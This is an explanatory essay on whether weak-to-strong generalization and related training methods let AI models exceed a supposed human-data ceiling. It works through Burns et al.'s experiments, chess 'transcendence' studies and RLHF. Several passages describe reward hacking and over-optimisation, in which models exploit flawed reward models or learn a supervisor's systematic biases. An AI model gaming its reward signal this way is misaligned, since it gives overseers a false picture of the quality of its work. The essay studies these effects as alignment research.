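# Whether weak-to-strong methods lift the human-data ceiling on AI capabilities

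## What is the argument, and what are weak-to-strong methods?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model trains on labels from a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People steer today's models by judging their output, but if a future model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, people will no longer be able to tell good work from bad, and their judgements will become a poor basis for training. This problem was hard to study directly in 2023, so the team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

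Some prominent researchers hold that a model that learns only from people will stop improving near human level. We can call this supposed limit the human-data ceiling. If a model can surpass a flawed supervisor, perhaps it can surpass human supervisors too. This research, which began as safety work, would then also make AI systems more capable. Demski (2025), in an essay also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, introduces the idea as "an approach to alignment (and capabilities)". Whether the inference holds depends a good deal on where a model's abilities come from.

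### How language models learn from people

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Predicting well across textbooks, computer code and chess games requires a fair amount of grammar, fact and method, which the model learns in the process. Developers call the result a base model. It continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions, and it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

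Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples can be demonstrations, where people write the responses they want and the model trains to reproduce them. They can also be proposed answers with labels such as "correct" or "incorrect", and the model trains to predict the labels.

Writing demonstrations is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Developers therefore also show people several responses to the same request and ask which is best. They then train a separate model, called a reward model, on these comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model can score any response, including ones no person has seen.

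Reinforcement learning uses those scores. A model makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes a response and the reward model scores it, and this repeats many thousands of times. Because the assistant writes its own attempts, it can produce a response that no human would have written. But the score is still a prediction of human approval, so an excellent response that people would underrate earns a low reward.

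### A weak-to-strong experiment, step by step

The experiment starts with a task whose correct labels, called the ground truth, are known. An example is judging whether the proposed answers to a few thousand science questions are right or wrong. Burns and colleagues make the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels. They then have it label questions that were not in its training set. Some of these labels are wrong, and the errors are the kind that small models tend to make.

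Next they fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the fresh batch using only the supervisor's labels and no ground truth. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. This measured score could be confused with the human-data ceiling, which is a conjecture about where learning from people ends. Finally, they score all three models against ground truth on the same test questions.

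The third model is there because a student's score means little alone. A student with 75% may have got nearly everything out of a hard task, or may have wasted most of what the large model could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the student on a scale between the other two:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. These figures are invented, but the supervisor's 60% is realistic. In the opening example of Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given days before the paper came out, the supervisor was a little over 60% accurate.

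The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that fits its training signal perfectly would have a PGR of 0. It would give exactly the labels its supervisor would give, errors included, and so score 60%. The gain therefore depends on the student being somewhat bad at what its training rewards. Demski compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and the typos mostly break the grammar, so the reader learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

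PGR is also a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a strong ceiling of 90% give a PGR of 0.5 as well. PGR isn't very informative when the supervisor and the strong ceiling score nearly the same. For this reason, EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1.

So far "weak-to-strong" has referred to an outcome, but people also use it for a kind of technique. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), is largely an attempt to distinguish the two. In this argument, a weak-to-strong method is a training procedure meant to produce or increase that outcome. The simplest one just fine-tunes the student on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training objective that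 reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. In another variant, which they call bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still.

All of these methods use the supervisor's judgement as it is, whereas scalable oversight techniques try to improve that judgement, for example by having one model criticise another model's answer before a person evaluates it.

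### The argument in numbered form

1. A model that learns only from human demonstrations and human judgements stops improving near human level.
2. Weak-to-strong methods yield students that perform better than their supervisors.
3. Humans can take the supervisor's place.
4. Therefore weak-to-strong methods remove the human-data ceiling, and research on them advances AI capabilities.

The premises have different origins. The first is a view about learning from people, and it makes two claims, either of which could be false without the other. The first claim is about demonstrations. DeepSeek-AI (2025) says in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, that a model confined to replicating human thought is "inherently capped" by the examples people provide. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree that imitation reproduces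 many human abilities "to a competent level" but probably goes no further on many important tasks. They extend the claim to human judgements. If an expert rates an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the expert will mark down good strategies they don't appreciate, and the agent will never learn them. Silver and Sutton say this usually results in "an impenetrable ceiling".

David Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's game-playing systems, left to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gives the company's valuation as $5 billion. But Silver and Sutton draw a different conclusion from the first premise. They propose to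 get past the ceiling with reward from the world itself, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material, and without weak-to-strong training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, treat it as an open question whether training on human feedback fundamentally limits what a model can do.

The second premise is an experimental finding. Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every setting they tried, though by widely varying margins. The third is closer to a plan. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that their paper uses weak supervision from small models "but eventually we want to use supervision from humans". A reply in the Alignment Forum discussion calls humans as the weak teacher "the endgame".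 Replacing a small model with a person is a bigger step than it seems, because the student's gain depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as how many.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the student outperforms the people who labelled its data. The student
exceeds the human-data ceiling only if we also assume that the ceiling is those people's level of performance. The phrase "human level" makes this assumption easy to miss.

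### What "human level" can mean

No single scale measures AI capabilities against human ones. Leike notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have beaten any human at a trivia quiz but lost to most educated humans at arithmetic. A claim about human level therefore has to name a task. It also has to say which humans, and people give at least three answers to that.

One possible ceiling is the level of the average contributor, the typical person who produced the text, demonstrations or labels. DeepSeek-AI make this kind of comparison when they plot their model's results on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against the mean score of human entrants. If the ceiling is here, premises 2 and 3 fit the conclusion well, because ordinary contributors are also the most likely to do the labelling. Premise 1 is harder to defend, because pretraining text includes the work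 of specialists, and it is hard to see why a model that learns from all of it should stop at the average. The limit that the argument promises to remove may therefore never have existed.

"Human level" can also mean the best expert in each field. Demski has something like this in mind when he estimates that weak-to-strong training can bring out roughly the best of what the pretraining data contains, which in many domains means top human performance. This reading makes premise 1 more plausible, but the supervisors may now perform below the ceiling. In the worked example, suppose the supervisors are human labellers who score 60%, and the best specialists would score 85% on the same questions. The student, at 75%, has beaten its supervisors and has a PGR of 0.5, but it is still ten points below the ceiling. For the argument to work, either the supervisors must themselves be the top experts,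 or the student must improve enough to surpass experts who took no part in its training. A model that equalled the best expert in every field would be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived, yet it would not exceed this ceiling in any field.

The most demanding reading covers everything humans jointly know. Silver and Sutton use this reading when they write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot capture them. This makes premise 1 nearly true by definition for pure imitation. But if a model combines two published results that nobody had put side by side, it is unclear whether the consequence was already part of what humans jointly knew. Premises 2 and 3 now add very little to the argument, because no labeller or panel of labellers holds all of human knowledge, and outperforming them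 is therefore almost no evidence of going beyond it.

The argument looks strongest when the meaning of "human level" shifts partway through, because no single meaning makes both premise 1 and the step from premise 3 to the conclusion convincing. Premise 1 is most convincing if "human level" means humans' joint knowledge, while the later step is most convincing if it means the level of the people who happen to be labelling.

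### Better than the supervisor, or better than before?

A separate problem is that "better" in premise 2 means better than the supervisor, whereas a claim about capabilities needs a comparison with what the student had already learned elsewhere. The student was already a large pretrained model before the experiment, so some or all of its 75% may be latent capability, meaning something it could already do or represent but did not show until training or a suitable prompt brought it out. This process is called elicitation.

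A listener at Burns's talk asked how well the large model did before it was fine-tuned on the weak labels. Burns answered that a base model only predicts the next token and does not do the task by default, and that its score after training on ground truth is the reasonable measure of what it can do. That is a fair reply for an experiment about elicitation, but it doesn't settle whether training on weak labels adds capabilities. The three scores and the PGR could be exactly the same whether it does or not. Suppose the large model would have scored 75% with a well-chosen prompt before any fine-tuning. The student still beats its supervisor by 15 points and its PGR is still 0.5, but the training has added no ability. The results could also be the same if the large model had no means of getting above 65% until it trained on the weak labels, and something in that training produced a new skill.

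Burns and colleagues expected the first of these. They write that, for alignment, the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the strong model already knows, not teach it anything new. Their measure fits that expectation, since a PGR of 1 means that weak labels elicited as much as correct labels would have. But the strong model learned most of what it knows by pretraining on text that people wrote. If its lead over its supervisor comes from that pretraining, the lead comes from human data, and any human-data ceiling applies to the strong model too.

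## Does training on human demonstrations and judgements stop at human level?

Pretraining adjusts a model until it predicts what people wrote, so one might expect the model to write about as well as they do. There is a proof of this for the simplest kind of imitation, but it relies on a few assumptions. Most of the evidence against premise 1 comes from cases where one of those assumptions doesn't hold.

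### What a perfect imitator does

Suppose that in a certain chess position 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A model trained on their games gives each possible move a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the move the player chose. If it gave A a probability of 100%, the penalty would be infinite whenever someone played B or C. The average penalty, known as cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. With enough data, the model therefore converges on the distribution of its demonstrators' moves. If A is the only good move and the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it will blunder 40% of the time, as the players did.

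Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a theorem. They imagine *k* experts who answer the same kinds of question, each equally often. If $f_i$ is expert *i*, $\hat f$ is a model that has fitted the experts' answers perfectly, and *R* is average reward (the share of right answers, say), then

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that perfectly imitates a mixed group of experts performs only at the group's average, so it never beats the best expert. This makes the limit lower than the one in premise 1. But the proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model answers by drawing at random from the distribution it has learned.

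The researchers who assert premise 1 have other reasons for it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI hypothesizes that imitation keeps a model from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways", and uses this to justify skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. They also report that their model beat counterparts trained on human demonstrations. That is good evidence that another training signal worked better on mathematics and code, but it doesn't show where a model trained on demonstrations alone would have stopped improving.

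Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. This could well slow progress, but it gives no reason for progress to stop at human level in particular. Their other argument is a thought experiment. An agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and an agent that can't do so becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example is persuasive because everyone in the ancient training data would have made the same mistake, but many human mistakes are not so widely shared.

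### Chess models that outplayed their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem by training language models on chess. They filtered about a billion human games from the website Lichess, all played in 2023, by player rating. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. The weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish is rated about 1550 on this scale. The models had only 50 million weights and learned from the games as plain text, one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

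They then varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks from its own probabilities. The program usually raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the 60%, 30% and 10% from the earlier example become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the model practically always plays the most probable move.

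The chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had trained on. They did so only at low temperatures, as the theorem requires. The team calls this transcendence, meaning that a model earns a higher average reward than the best expert who supplied its data.

The researchers suggest that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote. A weak player often plays sensibly for a long stretch and then makes one terrible move. Different players go wrong in different places, so in any given position the blunder tends to be a minority choice, and the model stops playing it. This fits their measurements from 100 games by the 1000-limit model, in which Stockfish estimated the winning chances after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance by only about 2 percentage points, from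 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the improvement was more than 5 points. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

As the sampling temperature approaches zero, a model trained to imitate people gives the most common answer in its training data. Zhang and colleagues show that such a model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most common answer beats every expert. Whether imitation stops at human level therefore depends on how people's mistakes are distributed. A model can outperform even a single demonstrator. If someone knows the right answer but occasionally writes a random one, the right answer is still the most common, so a low-temperature imitator of that person makes no mistakes.

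The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The team hypothesizes that these players were too alike. They measured how varied players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The hypothesis is plausible, though it rests on three models and on a measure that misses most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. If it's right, it counts against using this method to surpass the best experts, since the gain had already disappeared among players far short of mastery.

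The quality of the players in the training data still matters at low temperature. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a match between a newer chess transformer and the 1500-limit model, in which each played its most likely legal move. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. The models also differ in design, so we can't attribute the whole margin to the training games, but *CHSM8* gives *Transcendence*'s rating limit as the reason to expect a large gap.

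Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights on a reading-comprehension test, and lowering the temperature improved their scores. They didn't compare the models with the individual people who wrote the training text, so the result shows only that removing noise helps with language too. They also write that their chess result gives no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

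### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The arithmetic of voting shows how large the gain can be. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.837$$

A model that learned to give the majority's answer would score 83.7%, nearly 14 points above any of the experts it learned from. With more such experts, its score would approach 100%.

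Now suppose that a fifth of the questions touch on a misconception all five experts share. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each still scores 70% overall. The majority now gets 98.4% of the ordinary questions right and none of the others, for a total of 78.7%. Adding more experts with the same misconception could never raise the total above 80%. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each expert is right only 30% of the time, the majority of five is right 16.3% of the time.

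When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up to the chess study by some of the same researchers. They invented a world of people, countries and jobs, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs these experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. Because the world was fictional, GPT-2 could not have learned the facts in pretraining, so here the student did exceed what it already knew.

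A drawback of majority voting is that it removes rare moves whether they are brilliant or terrible, so a strong player who sees something the others miss gets outvoted. This makes voting unsuitable for finding the best move that anyone in the data would have found. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, warns of a related problem in which a model trained on many players dilutes their individual traits into generic play.

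### Specialists, and questions nobody could answer

A model can also outperform its demonstrators without voting if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's, so each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the two. If each wrote 90% of the training text on their own subject and 10% of the text on the other's, a perfect imitator that answers at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time on both subjects. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any question.

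Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They prove that, with two experts, it can happen only if the expert who is better on a question is, on balance, also more likely to have written about it. They also tested it with simulated experts who each knew as little as 1% of the fictional world but mostly wrote about the part they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

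Sometimes the condition fails. If the lawyer and the cryptographer had each written nine-tenths of the text on the other's subject, the imitator would score 36%. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, suggests that this happens with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most are often the least accurate. He makes a similar point about fine-tuning on demonstrations, which shifts the model towards the answers of one group, usually paid non-experts, and may lose some of the specialist knowledge in the pretraining text.

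Cunningham also distinguishes several grades of "superhuman". An AI might make smaller errors than the average person, than the best single person, or, hardest of all, than whichever person does best on each question. The chess study's definition of transcendence corresponds to beating the best single person. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily get that far by reducing noise and combining specialisms. But a model that answers law questions like a good lawyer and chemistry questions like a good chemist still hasn't beaten the lawyer at law. To do that, he argues, a model has to combine what different people know, draw better inferences from the same data, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

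Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine knowledge in this way. Suppose one expert knows where a fictional woman was born, and another knows who governs that town. Neither can name the governor of the woman's birthplace. The team trained a model with a billion weights on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Rephrasing the separate facts in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. So the model answered questions that none of its sources could, but not reliably, and the experts in this test had no false beliefs. The team adds that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and linking two known facts is still some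 way from finding a method nobody has used.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to find. Cunningham mentions that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did fairly well in Catalan although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. He admits he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. He adds that one might be hard to identify because many benchmarks treat human answers as the correct ones.

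### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that prediction can also demand abilities that no contributor had. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asks the reader to imagine predicting every next word on the internet. Somewhere there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper can look at what their experiment showed, while a model that hasn't seen the data has to work out what would have happened. Predicting exactly which mistake a person will make also takes more understanding than the person has when making it.

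If this is right, the pretraining penalty can keep falling long after a model has matched the people who wrote the text. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a blog post, calls the human-ceiling argument common and gives the same reply.

Several readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay accept this point but say it proves less than the essay suggests. Knowing the lowest possible penalty is little help in predicting how low a particular system can get, and Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models obviously won't factorise large numbers. One commenter adds that people can be outperformed at nearly every task, including calculating the digits of pi. So the argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling, that the training signal would run out at human level, but it doesn't show that any model trained this way has passed that level.

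Whether a model shows such an ability may depend on the prompt. Cunningham compares asking where Venus will be on 16 June with having the model complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A model that had found a pattern in astronomical records unknown to any astronomer should answer the question as an astronomer would, mistakes included, but complete the sentence correctly. The example is hypothetical, and he knew of no clear real case, but it weakens Silver and Sutton's thought experiment. The writers of 5,000 years ago may have shared a false theory of the heavens, but if they also recorded what they saw, the training data would contain evidence against the theory. Because human text includes measurements of the world as well as opinions about it, a model trained only on that text is not confined to human opinion, although it can't collect the observation that would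 settle a question.

### Judging what you cannot produce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to recognise the better attempts, so it needs no demonstrations. According to Cunningham, people can recognise better work than they can produce because they judge using tacit knowledge that they can't state or act on directly. If a model learns to predict those judgements, training can search for the output the judges would favour most, which they could not do themselves.

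Cunningham's main example is a study by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise text using people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and a later study of the same approach found a figure of 80%. Cunningham warns that the comparison may be unfair. The raters in the Stiennon study followed explicit criteria, but as far as he could tell, the people who wrote the summaries had no incentive to meet them. The model may have done better partly because it was trained on ratings that used those criteria.

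A judge may not need to recognise the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) examines whether a model can learn from experts who say only "this option is wrong", on questions that span too many fields for any single expert to answer. In principle, it can. If a question has four options and three specialists who don't know the answer each correctly rule out a different option, the remaining option is the right one.

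A model trained on human judgements can surpass the person judging it, but mistakes that person never notices can limit its progress. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and a mathematician who checks them accepts all the correct ones along with 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the mathematician accepts 100 that are correct and 45 that are not. If the developers train the model to write proofs like the accepted ones, about 69% of its new proofs will be correct, even if the mathematician could not prove any of the theorems. But if the 45 faulty proofs all contain a kind of mistake that the mathematician never notices, the mathematician will accept every proof in the next round, and the model will stay at 69%. It could get worse if the mistake makes proofs easier to write and training begins to favour it.

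This limit is Silver and Sutton's "impenetrable ceiling". It is real, but it depends on what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. It also applies only to ratings given before the outcome is known, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If someone bakes a cake and reports how it tastes, they count that report as a grounded reward.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, but this advantage has limits. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model criticises another's reasoning in words. When the critic was up to 13 percentage points better than the other model at solving the problems itself, its criticism generally raised the other model's score by 5 points or less. In all three cases where the critic was worse, its criticism lowered the score. Three cases are very few, the critics were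 models, and writing useful criticism is harder than picking the better of two answers. Still, the result counts against assuming that a weaker judge can always help.

### When the reward model is the weak point

In practice, a reward model scores most of the attempts instead of a person. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats human judgement and reward models as separate levels of supervision, and notes that each step away from direct human judgement introduces its own kind of error. A reward model repeats its raters' errors and also makes some that the raters would have caught.

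Suppose that a model's answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's scoring errors vary independently by the same amount. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will, on average, score 2.2 above a typical answer but be only 1.1 better. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The chosen answer is a real improvement in both cases, but half of its apparent lead comes from scoring error, and that error grows with the number of answers.

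If the errors are systematic, quality can fall. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers will push the assistant towards longer and longer ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic study of this problem, known as over-optimisation, in 2022. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts their finding that the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that, past some point, training harder against an imperfect reward model can lower performance as measured by a better one.

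Later research describes the problem in more detail but has not removed it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion weights to stand in for the human raters, and trained much smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on its feedback. They fitted a formula that relates true performance to the amount of feedback and to how far optimisation moves the assistant from its starting point, and it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation. They find that the process behaves much like choosing among random candidates using noisy comparisons, as in the example above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that collecting new human judgements as the assistant changes, and retraining the reward model on them, slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement than the one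 before.

When training *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. They did need one for general requests, but they limited preference rewards to the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, having found that using them for longer could lead to the same exploitation. Predicting human preferences is also the task on which Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong students did worst.

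None of this shows that training on human judgements stops at human level. Over-optimisation begins wherever the reward model becomes unreliable, which could be far below human performance on one task and above it on another. More feedback can correct the reward model's mistakes only if the people giving it wouldn't make the same ones.

### Which version of premise 1 survives

If "human level" means the level of the average contributor, premise 1 is false. Chess models trained only on their contributors' games outplayed even the best of those contributors. If it means the level of the best expert in each field, the premise is unproven. In theory, a model could pass that level by combining what different experts know, but this has been demonstrated only in a fictional world, with inconsistent success. The chess models' advantage also disappeared as the contributors' skill increased. People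 who can recognise work better than their own can use their judgements to train a model to produce it, until they can no longer recognise improvements or the reward model no longer matches their judgements.

A narrower claim holds up. A model that learns only from people can't reliably correct an error that its demonstrators share, their recorded observations don't expose, and its judges can't see. Such errors may be common at the frontier of a science and rare in everyday office work, so the claim doesn't put the limit at any one level of ability. It does mean that weak-to-strong methods face a harder test than premise 2 suggests, because a student that only discards its supervisor's random mistakes, as the chess models did, would still make these shared errors.

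## What have weak-to-strong experiments found?

Premise 2 would be unremarkable if weak supervisors made only random mistakes, because a student could average those out, as the chess models did with weak players' blunders. But a small language model makes systematic mistakes on some kinds of question, and Burns and colleagues note that these are much harder to correct for than random ones. Their experiments, released in December 2023, tested whether a larger model can outperform a supervisor that makes such mistakes.

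The team used base models from the GPT-4 family and paired supervisors with students of many sizes. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. They converted 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model is given the moves of a game so far and must give the best next move. For the last task, reward modelling, they used the human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

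### Plain fine-tuning on weak labels

How far students outperformed their supervisors depended on the task. On the language datasets, performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 0.2 even when a very small model supervised a very large one, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some chess students scored lower than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

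Human supervisors won't become much more capable as models grow, so the most relevant trend is how PGR changes when the supervisor stays the same and the student gets larger. PGR rose on the language datasets but fell on chess, because the strong ceiling there kept rising while the students' accuracy levelled off. PGR was low throughout on reward modelling, which is the closest of the three to how developers use human judgement today. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision will probably not be enough for superhuman models.

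The basic effect also appears in models from other developers. EleutherAI had a model with half a billion weights supervise the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. EleutherAI measured how reliably the models ranked right answers above wrong ones, rather than their accuracy, so its PGRs aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Still, premise 2 is well supported if it means only that students tend to beat their supervisors by some amount, at least for language tasks with small models as supervisors.

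### How students learn their supervisors' mistakes

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor, so the gain tends not to last. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy against ground truth during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

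The student got worse at the task while training on examples it had never seen before, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen several times. Suppose a supervisor judges science answers fairly well but tends to mark long ones as correct. A large pretrained model may already represent the difference between true and false answers, so a little training is enough to make it answer accordingly. With more training, it can fit the labels better by also learning to favour long answers. Given unlimited data, it would learn the supervisor's habits completely, and PGR would fall to zero.

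Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small neural networks. When training data was plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but training it for too long could make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that a student improves on its teacher only if something limits what passes through both stages of training, tightly enough to keep out the teacher's errors but loosely enough to let the useful signal through.

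On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training early, at the point that scored best against ground truth, raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. They describe this as cheating, because a real weak supervisor can't provide the correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels is legitimate, but it captured only about a third of that improvement.

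Burns and colleagues found that all the students copied some of their supervisor's errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones trained in the same way, despite having more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. If so, part of the gain depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to learn.

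### Three ways to increase the gain

To discourage this copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student trains towards. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the student gives to a proposed answer *x* being right, and $f_w(x)$ the probability the weak supervisor gives it. In plain fine-tuning, the target is $f_w(x)$. The auxiliary confidence loss mixes in the student's own verdict:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

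CE is cross-entropy, the penalty used in pretraining. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's probability $f(x)$ rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the target comes from the student itself.

Suppose the student gives an answer a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which would reverse its verdict. Burns and colleagues instead mix the supervisor's label with the student's own verdict, which here rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value they used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. At this $\alpha$, whenever the student's verdict rounds to 1, the target can't fall below 0.75, whatever the supervisor's label. The supervisor's influence is greatest at the start, because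 $\alpha$ begins at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training.

The student could satisfy the new term by becoming confident that every answer is right. To prevent this, the team set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as a yes, which roughly matched the share of right answers in their datasets. This is easy for yes-or-no questions, but the team say it's practical only when there are few possible answers.

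With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. But the method made smaller students slightly worse and did little when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels.

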